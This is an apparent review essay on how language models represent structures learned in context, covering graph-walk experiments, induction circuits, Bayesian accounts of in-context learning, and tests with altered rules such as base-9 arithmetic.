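Changing two numbers out of thousands redirected most of the predictions on the ring and the grid, so the model uses these components. But this doesn't show that it uses them as a map. When there are only a few words, a position in the drawing also identifies a word. The edit may have caused the later layers to process "apple" as "math" and then compute the neighbours of "math" in some other way.

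### When the prompt contradicts training

"Apple" and "sand" have no fixed order to unlearn, but the days of the week do. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and found that the hidden states of the seven days formed a circle in the first two principal components. (GPT-2 had such circles too and still could not do the sums, so a tidy circle is no guarantee of a correct answer.)

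Park and colleagues shuffled the days of the week, put them on a ring in the new order, and gave Llama-3.1-8B random pairs of neighbours from it. In the first two components, the days stayed in a circle in calendar order, and lines drawn between the new neighbours crossed it in a star shape. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth components, the only ones where the energy fell. An earlier version of the work, *Structured In-Context Task Representations*, described this as the context overriding the old meaning by using other dimensions. The later paper more cautiously describes the new structure as present but not dominant.

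"Dominate" here refers to spread, not influence on the answer, because PCA ranks components by how far apart they put the points. The model's predictions followed the calendar at first, quickly stopped doing so, and with enough examples followed the new order, even though that order was the smaller of the two structures.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, found that two structures can also coexist when neither came from training. They mixed random walks on a grid and a ring in one prompt, using the same 16 words for both. Both shapes appeared in the hidden states, in dimensions at right angles to each other.

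A prompt can do more than this if it states the new order outright. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the normal calendar did not apply and listed the days of the week in a scrambled order. They then correlated the distances between hidden states with the distances expected from each order. For the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, the correlation was 0.87 with the stated order and −0.03 with the calendar.

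The two studies measured different tokens, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Park and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the day words themselves. David and Fomin mainly used the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, but they also found the calendar order when they looked at the day word. Model size also matters. In David and Fomin's tests, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the calendar order even at the last token, and Llama-3.1-8B barely formed the new order. The old circle in the weekday experiment may therefore partly reflect the model and tokens that Park and colleagues chose.

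Even large recent models sometimes revert to a meaning learned in training. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tested models on phrases whose usual meaning conflicted with evidence given earlier in the prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro could retrieve the evidence in 98.9% of these cases but adopted the meaning the evidence supported in only 80.6%. Some of the other models had no such gap.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state smoothly around the weekday circle at an early layer. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states rather than a continuous range. Mentioning a time of day shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Likewise, a ring or grid drawn from a random walk shows where the words are, but it gives no reason to think that the space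 between them means anything.

### The comparison with human brains

Park and colleagues point out that people shown random walks have produced very similar results. In the best-known experiment, reported in *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017) showed 23 people pictures of objects in an order set by a random walk over a graph of 12 nodes. Each person saw about 1,600 pictures, not far from the 1,400 words in a typical walk given to Llama. The participants' task was unrelated to the graph. They pressed a button to report which way round each object was, and none noticed the structure.

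The next day, they saw seven of the objects in random order inside a brain scanner. A brain region tends to respond less to an object if it has just responded to one it represents similarly. In the entorhinal cortex, which is involved in navigation, the response to an object was weaker the closer it was on the graph to the previous object. Garvert and colleagues used these responses to reconstruct a map of the seven objects, and distances on this map correlated with distances on the graph at 0.65.

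The human map resembles a language model's map only to a degree. It came from signals averaged over all the participants, so it does not show any one person's brain. It also lasted overnight and appeared even when the order of the objects no longer followed the graph, whereas a language model's map depends on the walk still being in the prompt. The brain signals fitted a measure based on the number of paths between objects better than they fitted straight-line distance, so the human map was not a flat drawing. If averaging is enough to draw a graph, two very different systems could produce similar drawings without working alike.

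A follow-up by Baram, Nili and colleagues (2026), *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, suggests a further difference. They trained people for three days on two graphs with the same shape and the same objects in different positions. In a second scanning session, at least a day after the first, they found a representation of the shape that did not depend on which object was where. In Ransome's experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, when the same words moved to new positions on the same grid, the drawing appeared in almost entirely different dimensions. One would expect this if the model had built each map out of its particular words, with no general-purpose grid to attach them to.

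### What Park and colleagues concluded

Park and colleagues conclude that language models can reorganise their representations to reflect meanings "defined entirely in-context" instead of those learned in training. They think this ability emerges as the context grows, and suggest that longer contexts may enable others, including building world models from the prompt. They describe the causal link between the drawings and the predictions as strong but incomplete, and leave open how the drawings form. The ICLR Blogposts article argues that copying word pairs from earlier in the walk is enough to explain both the accuracy and the drawings. Lepori and colleagues found that models largely failed to use the structure for anything else.

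## Whether copying explains the reshaping

Language models may produce the grids and rings that Park and colleagues found without building a map of the hidden graph. Every pair of consecutive words in a random walk is an edge of the graph, so a model could follow the graph just by repeating pairs it has already read. Andy Arditi (2026) argues in the ICLR Blogposts article that a well-known mechanism in language models repeats pairs this way and produces the grids and rings as a side effect.

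### Induction circuits

Suppose a text contains "apple bird" and, some way later, "apple" again. Many language models will then raise the probability of "bird", even if the two words never appeared together in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced this behaviour to two kinds of attention head working in sequence:

1. A *previous-token head* moves information from each token to the one after it. The hidden state for "bird" now records that "apple" came just before.
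2. When "apple" turns up again, an *induction head* in a later layer looks for earlier tokens that carry this record. It finds "bird" and copies it forward, which makes "bird" a more likely next word.

The two heads together form an induction circuit. The second head depends on the first head's output, so a model with only one layer can't have this circuit. The circuit's rule works for any two tokens and doesn't rely on a fixed table of word pairs, so it is a real form of in-context learning, though a very simple one.

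Olsson and colleagues suspect that in large models the same heads also match words that are similar but not identical. If one word follows another in a text, and a word similar to the first appears later, the heads may predict a word similar to the second. This would let them help with translation, by finding the matching word in the other language and predicting a translation of the word that followed it. Olsson and colleagues give examples of heads behaving this way but haven't proved that it happens in general.

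### Tracing a graph by copying

In a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so anything the circuit retrieves is a legal next step. If the walk has included both "apple bird" and "apple house", the circuit can divide the probability between "bird" and "house". The model doesn't need to have seen every neighbour, because the score counts probability placed on any of them. On a grid, the word just before the current one is always a neighbour, so even a program that always predicted that word would score 100%.

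Arditi tested whether Llama-3.1-8B relies on induction circuits by setting the outputs of some of its 1,024 attention heads to zero. To choose which heads, Arditi gave the model 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 again, and ranked the heads by how strongly they attended to the token that had followed the current one in the first half. Arditi also ranked them by how strongly they attended to the immediately preceding token.

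| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | lost |

Without the top 32 induction heads, the model kept its grid but lost more than half its accuracy, so the grid alone is not enough to do the task. The model lost both the grid and its accuracy without the previous-token heads. Arditi concludes that the model traces the graph with induction circuits, and that the grid is a byproduct of their first step.

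The ablations do not rule out other mechanisms. An accuracy of 0.40 is about twice what a model would get by spreading its probability evenly over the 16 words. It also kept rising as the walk grew longer, whereas accuracy without the previous-token heads levelled off. Weaker induction heads outside the top 32 could explain the remaining accuracy, but so could another mechanism. Removing random heads is also a rather weak control, because previous-token heads probably feed many computations besides copying, and removing 32 of them may do general damage.

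### How mixing neighbours draws a graph

According to the copying explanation, the grid appears because a previous-token head adds some of the previous word's hidden state to the current word's. The previous word in a random walk is always a neighbour, so the hidden state for "apple", averaged over many occurrences, becomes a mixture of "apple" and its neighbours.

A long ring shows what this does. Give each word i its own vector eᵢ, with length 1 and at right angles to all the others, so that no two words are alike. Then add to each vector the average of its two neighbours:

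hᵢ = eᵢ + ½(eᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ₊₁)

The squared length of each new vector is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 3/2. The mixtures for two neighbouring words each contain both words' original vectors, with the word's own at full strength and its neighbour's at half strength, so their dot product is ½ + ½ = 1. The mixtures for words two steps apart share only the vector of the word between them, at half strength in both, so their dot product is ½ × ½ = ¼. Dividing each dot product by 3/2 gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

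| Steps apart | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

PCA would still show the whole ring, even though words three steps apart are no more alike than words on opposite sides. This is because mixing gives more weight to patterns that change gradually around the ring, as it did with four words. On a ring of 16 words, the two most gradual patterns are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a circle. One round of mixing raises their share of the total spread from 13% to 37%, which makes them the first two components.

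Each vector contains only a word and its two neighbours, and the experimenter's PCA combines these vectors into a ring. A PCA plot showing the whole graph is therefore poor evidence that the model has assembled the graph.

Arditi applied one round of mixing to 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers, using the connections of a four-by-four grid. PCA showed a shapeless cloud before mixing and a clear grid afterwards. The real model also showed signs of mixing. The hidden state for "math" varied with the word before it, tending to lie between the average positions of "plane" and "math" after "plane", and between those of "egg" and "math" after "egg".

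### Why the grid appears late

Arditi acknowledges that this toy model leaves out a lot. A real attention head alters the previous token's hidden state and passes on only part of it, and many layers then transform the result. The analysis also covers only the four-by-four grid, where copying pairs is enough to do the task.

The timing is harder to explain, because previous-token heads work from the start of the walk but the grid becomes clear only after many words. Some delay is inevitable, since a word has to follow each of its neighbours before its average can include them all. But Park and colleagues averaged over only the last 50 tokens, so walking further than that doesn't add more occurrences to the average. If each hidden state were a simple mixture of a word and its predecessor, the picture after 200 words should be about as good as after 1,400.

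Arditi suggests that the theory of Yang and colleagues may give a fuller account. In it, an attention head can use a word's neighbours wherever they occurred in the walk, so a longer walk gives it a more balanced sample of them. The hidden states for each word approach a fixed value, and the bound on their distance from it halves each time the context length quadruples. Each layer then mixes the output of the layer below, which sharpens the drawing further.

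This would explain the delay, but it is hard to reconcile with the ablations. Yang and colleagues describe their attention pattern as a generalised version of induction heads, yet the grid remained after the 32 strongest induction heads were removed. Perhaps the weaker heads were enough.

### Whether slow learning rules out copying

Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it because the model's accuracy rose slowly and then quickly, a pattern that neither version of their memorisation baseline matched. The first version assumes perfect copying once the current word has appeared once, and the stricter version requires two appearances. The stricter version therefore subtracts from the first the probability that a word has appeared exactly once in l random draws from n words, which is l(1/n)((n − 1)/n)^(l−1). For a ring of 50 words after 100 draws, this lowers the baseline from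 87% to 60%.

On honeycombs of 48 to 286 words, the model generally scored below both curves, which Park and colleagues took as a hint that it might be using a different process. But a model can score below a perfect copier without doing anything more sophisticated than copying. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* interprets its copying curves more cautiously, as showing when copying becomes possible.

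A more realistic alternative is a copier that becomes reliable gradually. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) studied transformers trained on sequences in which each token depended on the few before it. The transformers' induction circuits counted which tokens had followed which, but also gave some weight to partial matches and to a marker at the start of the text. The marker had the same effect as adding a fixed number of imaginary observations, spread evenly over the vocabulary.

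Suppose a circuit matches the current word exactly and has c imaginary observations. After k earlier occurrences of the word, the probability it gives to the words that followed is

k / (k + c).

The imaginary observations contribute almost nothing to the score because the vocabulary is so large. With c set to 20 for illustration, accuracy would rise like this:

| Earlier occurrences | Accuracy |
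|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 80 | 80% |
| 320 | 94% |

From the third row on, each row has four times as many occurrences as the one before, so the rows are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Park and colleagues measured the slope of accuracy against the logarithm of context length, and on that scale this copier also has a slow phase followed by a fast one. It would also need more context on larger graphs, because each word appears about once every m² steps on an m-by-m grid. The context needed would grow in proportion to m², a power law like the one Park and colleagues found.

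So the memorisation baseline neither excludes imperfect copying nor shows that Llama copies in this way. D'Angelo and colleagues trained their models specially for the task, and the copier's curve bends gradually, while Park and colleagues describe a fairly abrupt change of slope. The obvious next step is to fit a copier's curve to the real accuracy data.

### A belief about the graph

Another possibility is that the model behaves as if it were weighing hypotheses about where the text comes from. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe in-context learning this way. The model starts out doubting a hypothesis, and each example in the prompt adds evidence for it, with diminishing returns. After N examples, its belief is

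σ(b + γN^(1−α)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, b is the initial log-odds (negative if the model starts out doubtful), γ is the strength of the evidence and α sets how quickly the returns diminish. The examples were mostly yes-or-no questions answered in the voice of a particular personality. Across the five sets of personality questions, the formula's predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

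Kowalyshyn and colleagues applied the formula to graph tracing. (They cite Bigelow and colleagues as having found that belief and copying both contribute, but the "dual nature" in that paper's title refers to prompts and direct edits to hidden states.) They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that mixed 100-word stretches of a walk on a 16-word grid with stretches of a walk on a 16-word ring. They also assumed that the model would be more doubtful of complicated graphs:

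b = b₀ − λC.

Here C is the number of bits needed to list the graph's edges. Each edge takes 4 bits, so the grid's 24 edges take 96 bits and the ring's 16 take 64. The fitted λ was positive, which Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model is sensitive to the whole graph's structure. They argue that induction heads would accumulate transitions the same way on any graph.

This is weak evidence because, with only two graphs, b₀ and λ can fit any pair of starting values. A positive λ only means that the starting value for the grid was lower, which could have many causes besides complexity. For example, the grid has more edges, so each pair of words recurs less often in a walk of the same length, and this might slow down an imperfect copier.

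Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that the model learned the grid later when more of the prompt came from the ring. But a model that only copied from the prompt would be slower too, because it would have fewer grid steps to copy.

The S-shaped curve can't settle the question either. The imperfect copier's k/(k + c) equals σ(log k − log c), which is nearly the same as the curve's formula, with the imaginary observations acting as the initial doubt. D'Angelo and colleagues found that induction circuits matched the best possible Bayesian predictor in some of their tasks. In the simplest of these tasks, knowing what follows one token doesn't help predict what follows another, so the best predictor keeps a separate belief about each.

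Unlike copying, a belief about the shape of a graph would mean that seeing some edges changes the model's predictions about others. The most useful experiments therefore test transitions that never appeared in the prompt.

### Transitions the prompt never showed

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests with Gemma-2-27B. The first used a six-by-six grid with one word per node. The model read a walk of up to 1,024 tokens through the grid, then five more words that formed a valid path. In one condition, neither this path nor any four-word stretch of it had appeared before. In another, the whole path had appeared once near the start. The repetition made almost no difference to the predictions (about a tenth of a standard deviation), which Hosseini and colleagues take as evidence that the model was not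 relying solely on copying.

The test rules out dependence on copying long stretches, but an induction circuit needs only pairs of consecutive words. A six-by-six grid has 120 possible steps, counting each direction separately, so a walk of 1,024 words takes each step more than eight times on average. One more repetition should hardly affect a model that copies pairs.

The second test is much better. It used a walk on a hidden four-by-four grid in which each node stood for four words of similar meaning, such as animals or foods. At each step, the model saw one of the node's four words, chosen at random. The experimenters left out certain transitions between individual words whose nodes were connected. When they later inserted these transitions, the model gave higher scores to words from neighbouring nodes than to other words. The gap in scores was much larger than after a short prompt, but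 smaller than for transitions the model had seen.

Exact copying can't explain this, but the looser kind proposed by Olsson and colleagues might. Suppose "dog" and "cat" belong to one node, "bread" and "cheese" belong to the next, and the prompt contains "cat cheese" and "dog bread" but never "dog cheese". The model already learned in training which words belong together, so a circuit that treats "dog" as similar to "cat" could predict "cheese" after "dog" without representing the hidden grid.

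Hosseini and colleagues also added up the scores of all the neighbouring words, so words whose transitions had appeared in the prompt could account for some of the success. A stricter test would give each node four unrelated words and score only the missing transition. The model would then also have to learn from the walk which words share a node.

Hosseini and colleagues also measured how straight a path the hidden states followed from one token to the next. On the grids, the path became straighter as the context grew and the predictions improved. In question-and-answer tasks such as naming capital cities, the path became straighter over the fixed formatting before each answer but did not change consistently over the answer itself. The paper includes no interventions, so the straighter path could be another side effect of easier prediction.

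### Moving hidden states between prompts

Kowalyshyn and colleagues did intervene. They gave the model two prompts using the same 16 words, one a walk on a grid and the other a walk on a ring, both ending with the same word. They then copied the last token's hidden state from the grid prompt into the ring prompt at a chosen layer, a method called activation patching. A patch scored 1 if it moved the predictions all the way from ring neighbours to grid neighbours, and 0 if it had no effect.

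Patching scored 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. The layer-30 score is weak evidence about how the model works. Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers, so the hidden state at layer 30 is already close to the answer, and patching it will change the answer however the model computed it.

The researchers tried to rule out copying by looking separately at "held-out" edges, grid edges that had not appeared in the ring prompt. Patching at layers 26 and 30 favoured these too, which they took as evidence against a simple replay of observed transitions. But the hidden state came from the grid prompt, which could have shown these edges many times. A grid walk of 1,400 words takes each of its 48 possible steps about 29 times on average. An induction circuit could therefore have found the neighbour in the grid prompt, and patching would have carried the result across. To exclude copying,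 the test would need edges that are missing from both prompts.

Their other intervention is harder to explain as copying. They subtracted the average last hidden state for 1,000 ring prompts from the average for 1,000 grid prompts. Adding five times this difference to the hidden states in new ring prompts moved the predictions 0.449 of the way towards the grid, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. So a direction in the hidden states separates the two kinds of prompt and affects the predictions.

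It is less clear whether the direction represents the graph's shape. At its natural size, the difference moved the predictions only 0.087 of the way, and it worked much less well on individual held-out edges. Grid and ring walks also differ in simpler ways. On a four-by-four grid, the central words appear twice as often as the corner words, while on a ring every word appears equally often. If the words kept the same positions across prompts, the direction could partly reflect word frequency. The other control, which shuffled the grid and ring labels, would not detect this because shuffling removes every systematic difference between the two sets.

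They also argue that copying local transitions from a prompt containing both graphs would produce a single blend, not the two drawings at right angles that appeared. But principal components are always at right angles to one another, and two patterns may still be separable after they are added together. Running Arditi's toy model on both graphs at once would show what neighbour mixing predicts.

### An energy that went the wrong way

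In the same paper, Kowalyshyn and colleagues write that the geometry and the accuracy "move together", and the ring in the drawing became clearer as the context grew to 1,400 tokens. But their normalised energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828, which is puzzling because lower energy should mean a closer fit to the graph.

The energy probably did not change measurably, because the second figure's uncertainty of 0.076 is larger than the rise. Both values are also fairly high. Under this normalisation, hidden states unrelated to a 16-word ring would score about 1.07, and a perfect circle would score 0.08. One round of neighbour mixing on vectors at right angles would score 0.40, about half the energy measured in the model.

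The drawing can be clear even when the energy is high, because the energy includes every dimension and the drawing shows only two. The ring could become clearer in those two dimensions while the others became noisier. But the numbers don't support the claim that the representation as a whole came to fit the graph better.

### Removing the drawing

If the grid were purely a byproduct, erasing it should not reduce accuracy. Ransome tested this by finding the three dimensions that best captured the grid across ten walks with the same word positions, then removing them from the hidden states. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas removing three random dimensions left it at 89.7%.

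Removing the top two copying heads cut accuracy to 55%, and removing the three dimensions as well cut it further. Removing the top 32 copying heads cut accuracy to 28%, and removing the dimensions too cut it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the copying heads are responsible for most of the model's accuracy and that the geometry is part of how they produce it.

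The strongest version of the byproduct claim is therefore probably wrong, but this doesn't show that the model uses a map. An induction head needs information about which word came before each earlier token, and neighbour mixing is how the hidden states carry it. Erasing the dimensions where the mixing is clearest would therefore damage copying even if no part of the model used them as coordinates. Removing three random dimensions out of 4,096 is also a weak control, because they contain very little information of any kind. A better control would remove three other dimensions in which the words differ just as much.

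Copying, including the looser kind, can explain most of what models do when they continue a walk, but nobody has yet shown that it explains all of it. Kowalyshyn and colleagues may be right that a second mechanism works alongside copying, but none of their tests shows that one is needed. Copying uses only single steps, so a task that depends on how the steps fit together would be a better test. On such tasks, Lepori and colleagues found that the representations had little effect on the models' output.

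## Recognising a familiar kind of world and learning a new one

When a model adapts correctly to a prompt, it may have worked out how a new world is arranged, or it may only have identified which of the worlds from its training it is dealing with. If its training covered enough worlds, an observer can't tell which happened until the model is tested on a world that matches none of them.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

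Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that in-context learning is a kind of selection. They assume that every training document has a hidden "concept" that governs how its text unfolds. Biographies, for example, tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. If a prompt then pairs Einstein with "German" and Gandhi with "Indian", the model can infer the biography concept and predict "Polish" for Marie Curie. Its prediction is an average over all the concepts θ it knows:

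P(next word | prompt) = Σ P(next word | θ, prompt) × P(θ | prompt).

Suppose a model was trained only on weather diaries from two kinds of island. It rains on 20% of days on dry islands and 80% of days on wet ones, and each day is independent of the last. Nine diaries in ten came from dry islands. These shares are the model's prior, the weight it gives each possibility before it reads the prompt. For the first day of a new diary, it therefore forecasts a 26% chance of rain (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). The odds that the diary came from a wet island start at 1 to 9, and each rainy day multiplies them by four because rain is four times as likely on a wet island.

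| Rainy days in a row | Probability of a wet island | Forecast of rain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 31% | 38% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% |
| 5 | 99% | 79% |

The forecast has changed a great deal because the model has identified which kind of island it is on, not because it has learned anything new about weather.

Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, a predictor like this settles on the right concept. A wrong concept's weight relative to the right one is proportional to exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log of the ratio between the probability the wrong concept gives each example and the probability the right one gives it. In the table, r for a dry island is log(¼), or about −1.4, so its weight shrinks exponentially as examples are added. The proof is harder for real prompts because they join unrelated examples and so don't resemble training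 text. It assumes that the information within each example outweighs the confusion caused by the transitions between examples.

Real language models probably follow this account only loosely. In Bayesian updating, the average of the possible next forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, equals the current forecast. This is called the martingale property. In the island example, the first forecast of 26% rises to 38% after a rainy day and falls to 22% after a dry one, and the weighted average of these is 26%. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate this property.

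### A world with no prior weight

Suppose the new diary comes from an island where rainy and dry days strictly alternate, and training included no such island. A rainy day followed by a dry one has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on a dry island and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on a wet one, so each pair of days leaves the odds between the two kinds of island unchanged. After a thousand days, the model still forecasts a 26% chance of rain before every rainy day and a higher chance, 38%, before every dry one.

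More evidence can't help because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence, and the prior for an alternating island is zero. Even a tiny prior would be enough. If one training diary in a million had come from an alternating island, each pair of days would favour an alternating island by a factor of 1/0.16 = 6.25. After 16 days, its probability would be 70%.

Xie and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that the prompt's concept belongs to the training family. To test what happens when it doesn't, they trained a small transformer on documents generated from five concepts. Its accuracy on prompts from those concepts rose with the number of examples, but it failed to learn on prompts from five new, randomly generated concepts. Another copy trained on random transitions between tokens also failed, although its training data included every possible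 transition.

### Recognising and learning environments

The maze experiments of Wang, Chen and colleagues test this distinction in models that predict what an agent will observe after each action. (These are purpose-built world models, not language models.) The researchers distinguish environment recognition, in which a model uses the context only to identify a training environment, from environment learning, in which it builds its predictions from the context directly. If o is the next observation, q is the current situation and action, C is the context and e is a training environment, then

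recognition: P(o | q, C) = Σ P(e | q, C) × Pₑ(o | q)

learning: P(o | q, C) = P(q, o | C) / P(q | C).

In the simplest case, the learning formula counts how often o followed q in the context and divides by how often q occurred. On the alternating island, a model that counted what followed each kind of day would soon learn that a dry day always follows a rainy one.

Wang, Chen and colleagues derive a limit on the error of each method in an environment absent from training. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. After T steps of context,

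recognition error ≤ min[α(|E| − 1) / (3√T), D] + B

learning error ≤ √(2|O||S||A| log(4|O|/δ)) / √T.

Here |E| is the number of training environments, D is the largest distance between any two of them, and α measures how unevenly they differ. B is the distance from the new environment to the closest one in training. |O|, |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions, and δ is a small probability that the learning limit fails. (That limit also requires a long enough context.)

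The part of the recognition limit in square brackets accounts for the risk of picking the wrong environment, and it shrinks as the context grows. B remains however long the context is, because even the closest training environment is not the right one. The learning limit has no term like B, but it is higher for more complex environments. It also falls slowly, since halving it takes four times as much context.

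These limits are loose. For a toy world with ten fully visible states and four actions, the learning limit drops to 0.1 only after about 535,000 steps (with δ at 5%). An upper limit also doesn't show the actual error, so the evidence for two distinct mechanisms comes mostly from the experiments.

One experiment used versions of a cart that balances a pole, with different gravity, masses and pole lengths. The researchers trained models on equal amounts of data from 1, 4, 16 or 8,000 versions. Training on one or four versions gave good predictions only for those versions. Training on 8,000 versions from a narrow range worked about as well as training on 16 from a wide range, and training on 8,000 from the wide range worked best. However, that last model needed about ten steps of context before it predicted better than the four-version model.

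For 130 new carts, the researchers also calculated the error from using the exact physics of the closest training version, which is roughly what pure recognition should achieve. The largest errors of the model trained on four versions were close to this error, while those of models trained on more versions were lower. The models trained on more versions therefore can't have simply picked the closest version, but they may have blended several known versions, which could also give a lower error.

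In the other main experiment, models predicted the next camera image while moving through mazes. One model trained on 32,000 mazes and another on 128, with the same total number of images. The table shows their accuracy in decibels. Higher is better, and a gain of 3 decibels halves the squared error.

| Steps of context | 32,000 mazes: seen | 32,000 mazes: unseen | 128 mazes: seen | 128 mazes: unseen |
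|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.80 | 16.37 | 18.54 | 17.54 |
| 10 | 20.97 | 21.24 | 20.86 | 19.43 |
| 100 | 23.11 | 23.17 | 23.32 | 20.96 |
| 1,000 | 24.65 | 24.66 | 25.65 | 21.54 |
| 10,000 | 25.05 | 24.65 | 26.00 | 21.52 |

In the mazes it had trained on, the model trained on 128 mazes did better than the one trained on long walks through 32,000. In unseen mazes it stopped improving after 1,000 steps, with about twice the squared error of the other model. Training on many mazes was not enough by itself either. A model trained on 32,000 mazes in short walks of 100 steps reached only 20.31 in unseen mazes, even with 10,000 steps of context. Shuffling some of the observations in the context reduced performance more for the model trained on long walks through 32,000 mazes than for the one trained on 128, which suggests that the 32,000-maze model relied more on the context.

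This is good evidence that a model can learn the layout of a new maze from context. But the same program generated all the mazes on a 15-by-15 grid, so each unseen maze, like each hidden word grid, was a new arrangement of a familiar kind of world.

### From a list of tasks to a general rule

Researchers can use simpler settings to measure how many training tasks it takes for a model to stop relying on a stored list. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear functions with eight coefficients. Each prompt gave up to 16 noisy examples of one function. They varied the number of different functions in training and compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. A list predictor averages all the training functions, giving more weight to those that fit the examples.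 Ridge regression allows any coefficients but mildly favours small ones.

With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer matched the list predictor and did poorly on new functions. With more functions, it moved towards ridge regression. The researchers found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Extra training data on the same functions moved the transformer closer to the list predictor below this threshold and closer to ridge regression above it, where the extra data also made it better at functions it had never seen.

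Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour non-Bayesian because a Bayesian predictor whose prior is the training list would have kept to the list. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points out that ridge regression is Bayesian too, with a prior spread over all such functions. In this account, training trades accuracy against complexity. A long list is complicated to store, so a model may learn a general rule instead, even though the list would predict the training data better. With much longer training, the list's accuracy can outweigh its complexity. In the paper's experiments, models trained on a moderate number of tasks first handled new tasks and later lost that ability.

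Some studies have looked for this difference inside the network. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examined transformers that had learned a set of random processes. The hidden states that summarised the current task seemed to encode which learned process was likely rather than its transition probabilities, even when there was room for them. This looks like recognition, but *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that in-context learning was later replaced by a strategy that mixed learning from context with recall from the weights, and that the two strategies shared some circuitry. Recognition and learning may therefore be less separate than the two formulas suggest.

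The range of training tasks matters as well as their number. Goddard and colleagues' linear-function models began to handle functions from outside their training region once that region spanned about 120 degrees, regardless of the number of layers or coefficients. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) extends the work on task numbers to functions that depend on a single weighted sum of their inputs. More varied training again narrowed the gap in performance between old and new tasks, although one of the two learners became less accurate on the old ones.

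### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Nobody can count the tasks in a commercial language model's training data, so researchers can instead take a task that is very familiar to the model and change one of its rules. If the model still follows the original rule, it will give the original answer.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 11 tasks, including two-digit addition in unusual number bases. In base 9, one carries at nine instead of ten, so 35 + 46 is 82, not 81. GPT-4, working step by step, scored 98.2% in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It mostly understood the instruction, since it could give the next number in base 9 about 90% of the time. Its addition was more accurate in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74.0%), which are common in computing.

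With 16 worked examples, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose to 88.4%, roughly as expected if the model gave base 9 a low prior probability that evidence could overcome. Wu and colleagues say that base 9 is not a new concept, so their test measures how strongly a model defaults to the usual rule, not whether it can learn an unknown one.

*MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tested models newer than GPT-4 on arithmetic with nine kinds of altered rule, such as reversing the digits or adding a constant to every result. Without examples or a stated rule, the models could only guess, and most scored about 20% because ordinary arithmetic sometimes gave the right answer anyway. From examples alone, GPT-5 scored 73.3% with 8 and 87.2% with 512, while GPT-4o-mini scored only 47.2% with 512. When the prompt stated the rule, GPT-5 scored 83.7% without examples and 96.4% with 512.

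The mistakes also changed as the number of examples grew. With few examples, models often reverted to ordinary arithmetic. With more, they did this less but made new errors in applying the altered rule. A wrong answer after hundreds of examples may therefore mean that the model has found the rule but applied it badly. Specialised training lowered scores. With 64 examples, a Qwen model trained further on mathematics scored 20.4%, while the general version of the same size scored 34.7%.

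Some other results from this period support the same conclusion. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that the scores of two small models trained by trial and error on problems fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0% when problems contradicted familiar rules, for instance by changing the order of operations. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) changed the rules of a football shootout so that, for example, a team scored by missing the net. Models without built-in reasoning got about 90% right, while two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, got everything right. The task only required counting a few shots, so it shows little more than that these models can set aside a familiar rule when instructed to.

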